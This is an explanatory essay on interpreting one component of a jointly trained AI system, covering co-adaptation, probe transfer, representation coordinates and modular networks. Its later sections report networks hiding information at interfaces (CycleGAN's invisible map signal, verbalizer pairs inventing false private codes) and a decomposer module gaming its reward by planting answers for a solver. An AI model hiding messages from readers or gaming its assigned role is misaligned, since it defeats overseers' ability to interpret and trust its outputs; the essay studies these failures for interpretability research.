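# Interpreting One Component of a Jointly Trained System in Isolation

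## What does it mean to interpret one part of a jointly trained system?

Many AI systems consist of several neural networks joined end to end. For example, a chatbot that answers questions about photographs usually contains one network that turns an image into lists of numbers, and a second, much larger one that turns those numbers and the user's question into text. Interpretability researchers, who study what such networks have learned and how they produce their outputs, often examine one network alone and then draw a conclusion about the whole system. This is risky because developers often train the networks together, or train one to suit another, and a network trained this way may work properly only when connected to the other.

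A *component* is a part of a system with a definable input and output, and an *interface* is the point where one component's output becomes another's input. The upstream component turns its input into a *representation*, the numbers that the downstream component receives in place of that input. Training adjusts a network's *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a *loss*, a measure of how wrong the output was. In *joint training*, one component's loss changes another's weights, or developers fit one component to another's behaviour. This can lead to *co-adaptation*, in which the components adjust to each other until each works properly only with the other.

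### Three systems

In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) built a vision-language model from parts of unusually unequal size. The image encoder has about 400 million weights and comes from Kimi K2.6, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It cuts an image into patches and outputs one vector, a list of numbers, for each. A projector with 50 million weights maps each vector into the space where the language model represents words. The language model, GLM-5.2, has 743 billion weights and comes from a different Chinese developer, Z.ai. It processes the projected patches exactly as it processes words. Lee and colleagues trained only the projector, first on 131,072 conversations about images and then by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) on mathematics problems rendered as pictures. The developers of most current vision-language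 models also train the encoder and the language model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pairs a *policy*, the language model that writes responses, with a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score meant to predict human preference. In the standard recipe, as Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, set it out, developers train a reference model on example answers, fit the reward model to human preferences, and then train the policy to maximise

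E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference).

Here r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, the KL term measures how far the policy's word probabilities have drifted from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The two components are often closely related. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) start the reward model as a copy of the language model they are about to train, but replace the output layer that predicts words with one that outputs a single number.

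A low-rank adapter is a small add-on that changes what an already trained language model does without changing the model's own weights. Where a layer of the base model multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, the adapted layer computes Wx + BAx, and only the thin matrices A and B are trained. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds nearly 17 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8, meaning that the shorter side of A and B is 8, adds about 65,000. The interface between the adapter and the base model recurs inside every adapted layer, which makes it easy to miss. A takes as input *activations*, the intermediate numbers that the base model computes for a particular input, and the next base layer takes the sum Wx + BAx as its input.

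### How a loss at the output reaches a part upstream

Training measures the loss at the output and works backwards. For each number along the way it calculates how much the loss would change if that number moved slightly. These sensitivities make up the *gradient*, and the training algorithm nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. At an interface the calculation factors in two. With φ for an encoder's weights, z for its output and L for the loss,

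∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂z · ∂z/∂φ.

The factor ∂z/∂φ involves only the encoder, but ∂L/∂z depends on everything downstream. It measures how a small change in z would improve or worsen the answer, given the current weights of the projector and language model. With a different language model attached, the same encoder would receive a different gradient for the same image. Sometimes the encoder learns only from this gradient. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, for example, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder from scratch alongside a language model, using a loss that covered only text, with no targets for the image positions.

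Developers have two common ways to limit how components affect each other during training, and people mix them up. *Freezing* a component means leaving its weights unchanged. Gradients can still pass through it. In Lee and colleagues' system, the projector's training signal passes back through all 743 billion frozen weights of the language model. A *stop-gradient* blocks the signal at the interface between components. *FineART* (2026), a work on robot control, defines it as sg(x) = x in the forward pass and ∂sg(x)/∂x = 0 in the backward pass, so the downstream component receives the representation unaltered and its loss has no effect upstream.

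Unlike a frozen component, an upstream component behind a stop-gradient can keep learning from another loss. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) attached a new, randomly initialised "action expert", which outputs a robot's movements, to a pretrained vision-language model. They feared that gradients from the untrained expert would damage what the vision-language model had learned. Freezing the vision-language model failed in their experiments because its training had included no robot data, so they put a stop-gradient at the interface and trained it on a separate task of predicting actions as tokens (the word-like units that language models process). As Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, a fixed set of weights computes the same thing with or without a stop-gradient. Finding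 out whether gradients crossed an interface during training therefore requires looking at the training code or asking the developer, because an architecture diagram cannot settle it.

Reward models influence policies by a different route. In Asghari and colleagues' method, the reward model estimates the probability p that response Y beats an alternative, and the update shifts the policy's weights along (p − ½) · ∇ log π(Y | X), where π(Y | X) is the policy's probability of writing Y in answer to prompt X. The update makes a response more likely if p is above one half and less likely if p is below it. It uses only the value of p from the reward model, and no gradient passes through that model. The reward model's scores still shape the policy's weights, which is enough for joint training in the sense used here.

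### Four training arrangements

When developers train components together, all the weights are updated at once and gradients cross the interface between components. Brown and colleagues report that the makers of Kimi K3 trained its image encoder this way from scratch, and in their own controlled comparison such an encoder did as well as a separately pretrained one for the same total compute. An encoder trained this way never existed as a stand-alone model, so studying it in isolation removes it from the only setting in which it has had a function.

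Training *in sequence* gives each component its own stage, and each later stage starts from what the earlier one produced. For example, in what Asghari and colleagues call offline RLHF, they collect every preference judgement on responses from the starting model, fit the reward model, and only then optimise the policy against it. The reward model therefore gets no training on the kind of text that the final policy writes. Vision-language recipes separate the components less cleanly. *Hierarchical Pre-Training of Vision Encoders with Large Language Model* (2026) describes a widely used progression that trains the projector alone, then the projector and language model, and then the vision encoder as well. *MOSS-Video-Preview* (2026) explains that the language model is frozen at first because gradients from a vision side not yet aligned with it could degrade its language ability. Its developers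 later unfreeze everything so that the whole model can co-adapt. Because such a sequence ends in joint training, a description of only its early stages is misleading.

Training *in alternation* updates the components in turn, so that each affects the other's later training. In iterative RLHF, the policy writes responses, people or a stand-in for people compare them, the reward model is retrained on the comparisons, and the policy is then trained with the new reward model. Gauthier and colleagues stress that the policy therefore determines the reward model's future training data. Update frequency varies a good deal. Asghari and colleagues' periodic version gathers 400 batches of 64 prompts before refitting both components from their initial weights on all the data so far, while their online version adjusts both after every batch.

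*CAFE* (2026) alternately trains a search agent and a critic that gives it feedback on request, with both roles sharing one set of weights. The paper then pairs agents and critics from different training rounds. In rounds three to five, each agent did best with the critic from its own round. The last critic was not the best partner for earlier agents, as it should have been if training had simply made the critic better across the board. The match between partners also mattered, which is co-adaptation in the strict sense.

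The remaining arrangement *fits one part to another that is frozen*. Lee and colleagues' projector belongs here, and so does an ordinary low-rank adapter. Anything true of the frozen component's weights stays true after training, while the fitted component depends on the particular partner it was trained with. To initialize new projectors, Lee and colleagues looked for the best linear map (plus an offset) from the word vectors of the Kimi encoder's original language model to those of several of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The relative error was between 0.77 and 0.89, where outputting all zeros would score 1. So a projector made for one of these language models is only a very rough fit for another.

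A single component often passes through several of these arrangements. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, for example, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) start with a pretrained encoder, train only the projector while the other components are frozen, train everything together, and then train everything again on preference data. "The encoder" in that system could therefore refer to at least three sets of weights.

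### Why people study parts alone

Researchers may interpret one part alone because it is much smaller than the full system or because it is the only part they can access. The encoder in Lee and colleagues' system is roughly 1,800 times smaller than the language model that uses its output, and a university group can run it on one graphics card. A company may also publish an encoder but keep the finished product behind a paid interface, so an outside auditor can inspect only the encoder.

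Auditors would also much prefer to build a detector once and reuse it on a model's successors. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied four base models, each of which had at least two successors within months. Building a new detector for each successor means collecting labelled prompts, extracting activations and fitting the detector again.

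A finding about a widely used encoder, whether correct or mistaken, could apply to a great many products. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with their captions, as arguably the default vision component of multimodal language models. Brown and colleagues name SigLIP 2, a similar encoder trained on 40 billion image-text samples, as another common choice. Freezing a component sometimes also helps those who already use it. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) notes that if developers add image input to a text-embedding model without changing the model itself, its users need not recompute their existing databases.

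### The tools

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that predicts a property from a component's activations. The researcher picks a layer, records the activation vector x for each of a few hundred labelled inputs, and fits weights w and an offset b so that the score w · x + b separates, for example, harmful requests from harmless ones. Changes to x that are perpendicular to w don't affect the score, so a probe cannot detect most of what might change in a representation.

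A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an additional network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for something a person can name. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) fits such dictionaries to a fixed, pretrained CLIP encoder, using ImageNet photographs and no language model. It caps the number of active entries at 20.

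*Activation patching* replaces some activations in one run with those from another and checks whether the output changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used it on an image network trained to count shapes. They ran the network on a picture with two shapes and on a copy with one shape removed, copied the activations at a chosen position from one run into the other, and checked whether the network's count changed accordingly.

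*Model stitching* joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another, sometimes with a small trained layer between them, to test whether the two are compatible. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) stitched together versions of language models from before and after post-training (the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant) to find the depth at which their answers began to differ.

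Probes and SAEs need only the component, while patching also needs an output to measure, and the choice of output matters. Huang and Chang's network had its own counting layer on top, so their results concern that layer, not a language model that might later read the same activations. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) instead intervened on image tokens inside complete vision-language models and found that the tokens with the most influence on the answer often lay outside the object in question.

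### Three conclusions

Suppose a researcher studies the image encoder of a photo-answering chatbot and is interested in whether it represents the number of people in a picture. The study might support any of these statements:

- **The part contains the information.** "A linear probe can read the number of people in a photograph from the encoder's output."
- **The whole system uses it.** "When the chatbot answers 'three people', that answer depends on the count in the encoder's output, and changing the count there changes the answer."
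- **The finding holds for another version.** "The probe fitted on the encoder as first released still reads the count, unchanged, from the encoder inside the finished chatbot."

Probing alone supports only the claim that a component contains information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a large body of work from 2016 to 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but they urge care about what to infer from its presence. Huang and Chang's counting network shows why. In its final layers, probes on the image patches containing shapes read the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing the activations at those positions no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe did much worse, but copying one shape's activations from a two-shape picture into a one-shape run changed the answer from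 one to two. This was one small network on synthetic black shapes, so the layer-by-layer pattern may not generalise, but it is enough to show that a probe's accuracy, high or low, does not establish whether the network uses the information.

The claim about versions can be tested separately with *probe transfer*, which means applying a probe fitted on one version of a model, unchanged, to another version. Tsatsos compares the transferred probe with the successor's *own probe*, which is fitted afresh on the successor's activations and serves as the ceiling. This comparison distinguishes two possible reasons for a low transfer score. If the transferred probe fails but the own probe succeeds, the information is still there but has moved to where the old probe cannot read it. If both fail, no linear probe fitted on that data recovers the information, so the auditor cannot restore the detector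 by refitting it.

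## Why can a correct reading of a part mislead about the whole?

Training normally scores a system on its outputs, so two components can change together in ways that leave the output unchanged. A researcher who examines only one of them may describe its change correctly and still be wrong about the system as a whole. For the same reason, a probe that works on one version of a model can fail on the next even if the two versions behave identically.

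### One system, many sets of coordinates

The simplest case has an encoder f, which turns an input x into a vector, and a linear head, a row of weights w that multiplies this vector to give the output w f(x). Take any invertible matrix A, which means any linear change that another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Replace the encoder with one that outputs A f(x), and replace the head with wA⁻¹. The new system computes

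wA⁻¹ · A f(x) = w f(x).

The two systems give the same output for every input, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. The training loss can't distinguish them either, unless it includes a term for something besides the output.

Suppose the head is w = (1, 1) and the encoder represents two items as (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the outputs are 1 and 2. The table compares this system with two equivalent ones. One stretches the first coordinate tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, and the other rotates every vector by 90 degrees.

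| | Original | Stretched, A = diag(10, 0.1) | Rotated by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Second item | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) | (−1, 1) |
| Head | (1, 1) | (0.1, 10) | (−1, 1) |
| Outputs | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Cosine between the items | 0.71 | 0.99995 | 0.71 |
| Items whose second coordinate exceeds 0.5 | second only | none | both |
| Squared length of the head | 2 | 100.01 | 2 |

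Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is a standard measure of how alike two representations are. It rises from 0.71 to almost 1 in the stretched system, although that system distinguishes the items exactly as well as the original does. A probe fitted on the original system might pick out the second item by checking whether the second coordinate exceeds 0.5. This probe flags neither item in the stretched system and both items in the rotated one. A refitted probe still separates the items perfectly in each system. In the stretched one, lowering the threshold to 0.05 is enough.

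Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common measurements by the changes they survive. The number of dimensions the activations span survives any invertible A. Cosines, nearest neighbours and the directions of greatest variation survive rotation and uniform scaling, but not stretching. Distances and the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder survive rotation but not scaling. A probe has to change as the head does, so a probe with weights (0, 1) on the original system needs weights (0, 10) on the stretched one. Researchers usually fit probes with a penalty on squared weights, which would be a hundred times larger here. A refitted probe could therefore score worse on the same information.

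Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found the stretching problem in recommender systems. These systems learn a vector for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest from the dot product of the two vectors (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results). Engineers often use the cosine between item vectors to find similar items. Under one common training objective, which penalises only the combined product of the two sets of vectors, one can stretch the user vectors and shrink the item vectors by matching factors without changing any prediction. For models with as many dimensions as items, the paper derives a rescaling that gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero, so no item looks similar to any other, yet the recommendations stay the same. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items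 in five clusters, three ordinary rescalings of one trained model gave very different pictures of which items belong together.

Another common objective penalises the user vectors and item vectors separately, which leaves only rotations free, and rotations don't change cosines. In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) accepts the result of Steck and colleagues but attributes it to the training objective. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, stretching the vectors breaks that constraint for all but contrived sets of items. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because they already contain an arbitrary stretch. CLIP, the image-and-caption encoder, normalises during training, but its loss compares one vector for a whole image with one for a caption. A vision-language model typically takes a separate vector for every patch, and the constraint doesn't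 cover those vectors.

The derivation is exact only where one linear map feeds directly into another, but transformers contain such places. An attention layer, which determines how much each word draws on the others, computes a query vector and a key vector for each word and compares them only through dot products. Applying an invertible matrix to all the queries and its inverse transpose to all the keys therefore leaves the model's output unchanged. The position encoding in many current models limits which matrices can be used but still leaves some choice. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys based on the cosines between them. Given two sets of weights that compute the same function, KeyDiff could discard the keys of different words.

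An auditor may have only one set of weights to audit, and Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry in it is a fact. But it is a fact about those weights and the training run that produced them. Anyone who wants to generalise has to check that it holds across runs with different random seeds, which Yao and colleagues say researchers rarely do.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show how much a network's hidden layer can change while its answers stay the same. In two-layer linear networks, they moved the weights at random through solutions that all computed the same function, and a linear decoder fitted at the start rapidly lost accuracy. They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits, then optimised it further until its hidden activations on 1,024 training images, laid out as a picture, looked like two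 elephants. This didn't change its predicted labels on the training set. Ordinary training wouldn't aim for such a pattern, but a correct network evidently doesn't need a hidden layer that resembles its task.

Two equivalent models can also differ only within limits. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) considers models that score each possible output by a dot product with their final representation, as language models do. If two such models give identical probabilities on every input, and their representations vary in enough independent directions, then an invertible matrix converts one model's final representations into the other's. A linear probe that works on one would then work on the other after refitting. Real versions of a model behave similarly but not identically, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) finds that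 the guarantee then depends on how one measures the closeness of their outputs.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, observed the coordinate problem during ordinary training. Probes fitted partway through training fell to near chance within 1,500 more steps. Dingeto then used pairs of old and new activations, without labels, to fit a matrix and an offset that converted the new activations into the old ones. This restored the probes in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered about half of the loss, so some stretching had happened too.

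### Unread information and unfamiliar inputs

A component can also hold information that nothing downstream uses. If the encoder in the example had a third coordinate that recorded whether a photograph shows an indoor scene, and the head gave that coordinate a weight of zero, a probe could recover the property perfectly even though it had no effect on the output. Braun and colleagues did this in their digit classifiers by adding neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. Pretrained encoders probably contain plenty of unused information, since they were first trained on a different task and later training puts little pressure on them to lose what the new task doesn't need. One has to measure how much of an encoder's output a given language model leaves unused.

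Training also constrains a component only on the inputs it receives during training. If some direction in the input never varies in the training data, the weights applied to it can take any value without affecting the loss. When Braun and colleagues altered such weights, their classifiers performed just as well on ordinary digits but worse on noisy ones. A researcher who tests a component on noise or synthetic images could therefore find real behaviour that never appears in normal use. But using only ordinary images risks missing a weakness that an unusual input would expose.

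Components in the middle of a system are harder to interpret in isolation, because their inputs come from another component. For example, the language model in a chatbot that answers questions about photos receives projected image patches, which generally don't correspond to any word. A study that gives the model typed captions instead doesn't test how it behaves on patches.

Small samples can mislead as well. Yao and colleagues cite a finding by Kornblith and colleagues that when representations have at least as many dimensions as the researcher has inputs, any similarity measure that ignores invertible changes generally rates them all as equally alike. Similarly, a linear probe trained on 4,096-dimensional activations from 500 labelled inputs can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so only its accuracy on fresh inputs is informative.

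### Layers that work only with their neighbours

Co-adaptation can also develop between the layers of a single network. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested this in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), using ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. They divided its 1,000 categories into two random halves and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied and froze the first few layers of a trained network, gave the layers above new random weights, and retrained those upper layers on the same categories.

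Yosinski and colleagues copied the lower layers of a trained network, froze them, and retrained the layers above. The retrained network matched the original's 62.5% accuracy when they kept one or two layers. When they kept three to six, accuracy was lower, most clearly at four and five, and by six and seven it had nearly recovered. The frozen layers must have contained the necessary information, because the original upper layers had used them successfully. Yosinski and colleagues conclude that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in a way that the upper layers could not relearn alone. When they let the copied layers train as well, the loss disappeared.

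A common way to judge a component is to freeze it, fit a new head to it, and treat the resulting accuracy as a measure of what the component can contribute. This may underestimate the component, which may have worked better with the part it was originally trained with. The evidence comes from one early design, with few networks per setting because each took nine and a half days to train, and current training methods might make it easier to relearn the missing match between the parts.

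The experiment also separated the effects of co-adaptation and specialisation. Yosinski and colleagues moved layers from a network trained on one half of ImageNet to a network trained on the other half, which can hurt accuracy both by splitting co-adapted layers and by supplying features suited to the wrong categories. Comparing the results with the same-category runs, they attribute most of the loss at layers three to five to the split, and most of the loss at layers six and seven to specialisation. Transferring nearly the whole network between random halves reduced accuracy by 8%, compared with 25% when one half held man-made objects and the other natural ones.

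*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for text encoders. The researchers compared an encoder that spent part of its training predicting the next word with one trained only to fill in masked words. The detour helped, and the lower layers had to take part. Freezing them during the detour reduced the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) from 61.6% to 59.3%, while freezing the middle layers made little difference. But when the researchers copied the lower layers into the other encoder, the result was worse than either original. Some of this damage may come from a mismatch of coordinates between the copied layers and the rest of the encoder, since nothing was retrained after the transplant. The freezing result showed which layers had to change during training, but it didn't identify a part that carried the benefit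 on its own.

### Modules that don't do their named jobs

Some developers divide a system into named modules with specific jobs, partly so that people can follow its reasoning. A neural module network, for instance, turns a sentence into a small program and runs a learned module for each step. To check "all the dogs are black" against a picture, it might call find[dogs], pass the result to filter[black], count both sets and compare the counts. The program can look like an explanation of the answer even when it isn't one.

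Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked whether the modules do what their names suggest, which they call module-wise faithfulness. They used the NLVR2 dataset, in which the system judges whether a sentence correctly describes two images. For 536 examples, they marked the objects each module should have selected and compared them with the objects it did select. They supplied the correct programs so that errors in writing the program would not affect the comparison.

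One study's most flexible modular network judged 71.2% of sentences correctly, but its modules' selections had an F1 score of only 0.11, where the best attainable was 0.89. Training rewarded only the final answer, and the count module was powerful enough to do other modules' work. In one case, the find module produced meaningless selections and the count module still returned the right number. The word representations also let one module do another's work. In the phrase "red car", a language model's representation of "car" already reflects "red", so the find module can learn to look for red cars and leave the filter module with nothing to do.

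Closing off these shortcuts helped. A simpler count module, with fewer than 300 parameters and no access to the visual features, raised the F1 score to 0.28 at 69.6% accuracy. Subramanian and colleagues then hid irrelevant words from each module and pretrained the find and filter modules on another dataset that included the correct selections. Together, these changes raised the F1 score to 0.47 at 68.7% accuracy. The improvement was large and the loss of accuracy small, but the modules were still far from reliable. On DROP, a dataset of questions about text passages, directly supervising some modules reduced the paper's measure of error in module outputs from 11.2 to 6.5, with no loss in performance.

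Modules that did their jobs did not always generalise better. In the image experiments, the least faithful network tended to do best on new kinds of program, but in the text experiments, supervision raised performance on unfamiliar operations from 32.3 to 78.3. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, a review (Berlot-Attwell, 2021), describes a more favourable case in which Liu and colleagues found that most modules of an image-segmentation network performed the tasks they were named for, though one had become a preprocessing step. The review also notes the remedies' drawbacks, since simple modules can learn less and supervision requires extra labelling.

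Systems built from several language models have the same problem. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) paired a *decomposer*, which splits a hard question into simpler ones, with a much smaller *solver* that answers them. They trained both by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. Accuracy rose by 31 percentage points, but the share of sub-questions that contained the answer also rose, from 14% to 60%. The decomposer was increasingly solving the problem itself and giving the solver the answer to copy.

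In another system, a *reader* had to answer yes-or-no questions from a retrieved passage. Cao and colleagues replaced the passage with one that implied the opposite answer and checked whether the reader's answer changed to match. Before joint training with reinforcement learning, it changed 86% of the time. Afterwards it changed only 54% of the time, hardly above chance, although the system had become more accurate. The reader was relying on what it had memorised. An auditor who tested the reader before joint training would have correctly reported that it follows the evidence, but this would not have been true of the reader in the finished system.

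Cao and colleagues then penalised each module for drifting from its role. They measured drift by comparing how much a module's instructions altered its word predictions before and after training. With the penalty, the decomposer stopped planting answers and 86% of the accuracy gain disappeared. They took this to be the share that had come from the shortcut, but the figure depends on the strength of the penalty. In a separate sweep, the strongest setting suppressed the planted answers even further and still kept about a third of the gain. For the reader module, the penalty brought evidence-following back to 87% and reduced accuracy from 45% to 38%.

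### A hidden signal at the interface

A component's output can look right to a person and still contain hidden information that only the component trained with it can decode. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found this in CycleGAN, a method for translating between two kinds of image. They trained one network, F, to turn aerial photographs into maps and another, G, to turn maps into aerial photographs, using about 1,000 images of each kind. Two other networks scored how realistic the results looked. The loss also penalized differences between an original image and the result of translating it there and back, so that G(F(x)) ≈ x.

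The reconstructed photographs matched the originals suspiciously well. In one, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared, although the intermediate map showed the roof as solid grey. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so an ordinary map could not have contained enough information to restore the dots. F had learned to encode the missing details in faint, fine-grained variations in the map, and G had learned to decode them.

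Chu and colleagues confirmed this by disturbing the map. Random noise with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to notice, damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth changes, which affect the part of the map that people see, did little damage. The researchers could also make G produce a photograph of their choice by adding an invisible signal to almost any map. The required signal became weaker as training went on, which suggests that G was becoming more sensitive to such signals while F learned to produce them.

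Someone who studied F alone would correctly conclude that it draws good maps, but would miss half of what F does. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case as an example of AI finding a solution that its designers didn't intend.

Natural language autoencoders are a current example of this structure. A *verbalizer* turns a language model's activations into an English description, and a *reconstructor* turns the description back into activations. Developers train the two together to make the reconstruction accurate, and hope the description will explain the activations to people. Dingeto trained such pairs on synthetic stories and marketplace scenes, where the truth of every statement is easy to check. In all five standard runs, the pairs developed private codes, which are false statements that the reconstructor relied on to recover the activations.

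Dingeto exposed the codes by replacing the original reconstructor with one that had never trained with the verbalizer. In the parts of the description that carried codes, changing a statement affected the original reconstruction 53% to 89% of the time, but affected the independent one only 8% to 23% of the time. True statements kept their effect. The verbalizer also missed information in these runs. Probes could recover some facts about the marketplace 55% to 72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time.

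Whether private codes are common in larger systems is less clear. Dingeto found a different main weakness in a published verbalizer for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B. The reconstruction depended on the gist, and most of the missing details were never in the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also describes two precautions developers take. They first train both networks on summaries written by Claude, and they constrain training to prevent descriptions that only the reconstructor can exploit. However, Dingeto's pairs also started from correct descriptions, so a sensible starting point may not be enough.

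### What limits the freedom in practice

Real training favours some of the equivalent systems over others. Many developers use weight decay, which penalises large weights. In the worked example, stretching raises the squared length of the head from 2 to about 100, so weight decay would penalise the stretched head more. Braun and colleagues prove for two-layer linear networks that the solutions with the smallest weights all share the same pattern of similarities between inputs. Solutions that tolerate small random errors in their weights also share one. Solutions that perform well on new data or tolerate noisy inputs need not share one.

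Weight decay helps less with keeping old probes usable. A rotation leaves the head's length at 2, so the penalty does not change. The cosine also stays at 0.71, but the old probe still fails. A developer who trains with weight decay therefore has more reason to trust similarities between items than to reuse a probe on the next version.

Freezing one component is a stronger constraint. If the head must stay at w, the encoder can change from f to Af without affecting the outputs only if wA = w. For w = (1, 1), stretching by A = diag(10, 0.1) gives wA = (10, 0.1), so a frozen head rules it out. The encoder can still change in directions that don't affect the head's output.

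Pretrained starting points help for a related reason. The gradient has no component along a direction that leaves the loss unchanged, so plain gradient descent doesn't move in that direction. A short fine-tuning run that starts from a pretrained model will therefore often end near where it began. This doesn't always happen, because an update that changes the model's behaviour can also rotate its representations. Tsatsos found rotation between base language models and their distilled successors.

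*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an encouraging example. The researchers used adapters to make three copies of each of four base models, with each copy learning to conceal a different word: "moon", "ship" or "snow". They then applied each base model's verbalizer, unchanged, to its copies. It named the secret word at 14% to 27% of the positions tested. The verbalizer can't simply have guessed from the text, because it gave three different answers for copies that had processed the same text. Without a verbalizer trained on each copy for comparison, we can't tell how much the mismatch reduced its success rate, but the adapters had clearly left enough of the original coordinates in place for the original verbalizer to work.

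## What happens to an image encoder when a language model is trained on top of it?

Developers who start from a published image encoder, such as SigLIP 2, often train it further together with the language model, so the encoder in the finished product may no longer have the published weights. Two research groups have measured how this training changes the encoder, and their results seem to conflict. One found that a suitable kind of training strengthens the encoder's visual representations, while the other found that the original encoder outperformed the trained one on every test.

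### Preference training against ordinary fine-tuning

Song and colleagues connected SigLIP 2 encoders of four sizes (86 million to 1 billion weights) to Qwen2.5 language models of four sizes (0.5 to 7 billion) through a two-layer projector. They first trained only the projector on 558,000 captioned images, then trained all the weights on 3.2 million examples of questions, dialogues and captions. Finally, they trained two versions of each model on 20,000 examples, each with an image, a question, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻.

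One version received supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes the preferred answer more probable and ignores the rejected one. The other received direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] ).

π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preferences count. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, so the differences between the two answers matter most. In one example, both answers mention curtains on a window, but the curtains have a floral pattern in one answer and are white in the other.

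Song and colleagues suspect that such contrasts sharpen the encoder. For individual examples, they mapped the size of the gradient at each image patch. The DPO gradients concentrated on the region the question asked about, while the SFT gradients were more scattered. When the question was general, such as a request to describe the photo in detail, the two maps looked alike.

The researchers then detached the encoder and projector from the language model and fitted linear probes to classify ImageNet photographs, using a random subset of 50,000 images to save time. Accuracy was 1.83 percentage points higher after DPO than after SFT for the 400-million-parameter SigLIP 2 trained with a 3-billion-parameter language model. For the next smaller encoder, trained with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the difference was 1.96 points (roughly 50.5% versus 48.5%). DPO also did better when they froze six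 different encoders and trained a small network to label what each image patch shows.

With more examples in the last training stage, both SFT and DPO models got better at answering questions about images, but only the DPO encoders improved on the ImageNet probe. So an auditor can't conclude that a chatbot's encoder has improved just because the chatbot answers visual questions better.

The size of the language model had a larger effect than the choice between DPO and SFT. An encoder trained with the 7-billion-weight model scored 4.4 points higher than one trained with the 0.5-billion-weight model. Song and colleagues suggest that larger language models send the encoder more informative gradients. Vector length may also contribute. Larger language models represent words with longer vectors, so the projector's output, which these probes read, gives a linear probe more numbers to work with.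 Vector length can't be the whole explanation, because an appendix repeats the test on the encoder's own output and again finds that larger language models and DPO give better encoders.

The paper's title refers to reinforcement learning, but DPO is only a stand-in for it, because DPO trains a model on a fixed set of answers, not on rewards for answers the model writes itself. Song and colleagues therefore also tested GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and trains the model towards those that score better than the rest. After 1,500 steps on a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5-VL model, the encoder scored 53.9% on ImageNet, against 52.0% with SFT. The advantage over SFT is therefore not limited to DPO, although this check covers only one model.

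They also compared SFT with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, but the PPO model came from a project that had kept its encoder frozen. It still scored 3.2 points higher than its SFT counterpart on questions about text and charts, so a better score on visual questions evidently doesn't have to come from a change to the encoder.

The comparison between DPO and SFT also somewhat favored DPO. DPO learns from two answers per example, while SFT learns from one, and the dataset was built for preference training. When Song and colleagues switched to short answers that suit SFT better, DPO's lead in question answering with the 3-billion-weight model shrank from 1.7 points to 0.5.

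### Is the trained encoder better than the original?

The ImageNet results compare the encoder trained with DPO to the one trained with SFT. Song and colleagues report no score in their text or tables for the original SigLIP 2 on the same probe, so DPO may have improved the encoder or only damaged it less than SFT did.

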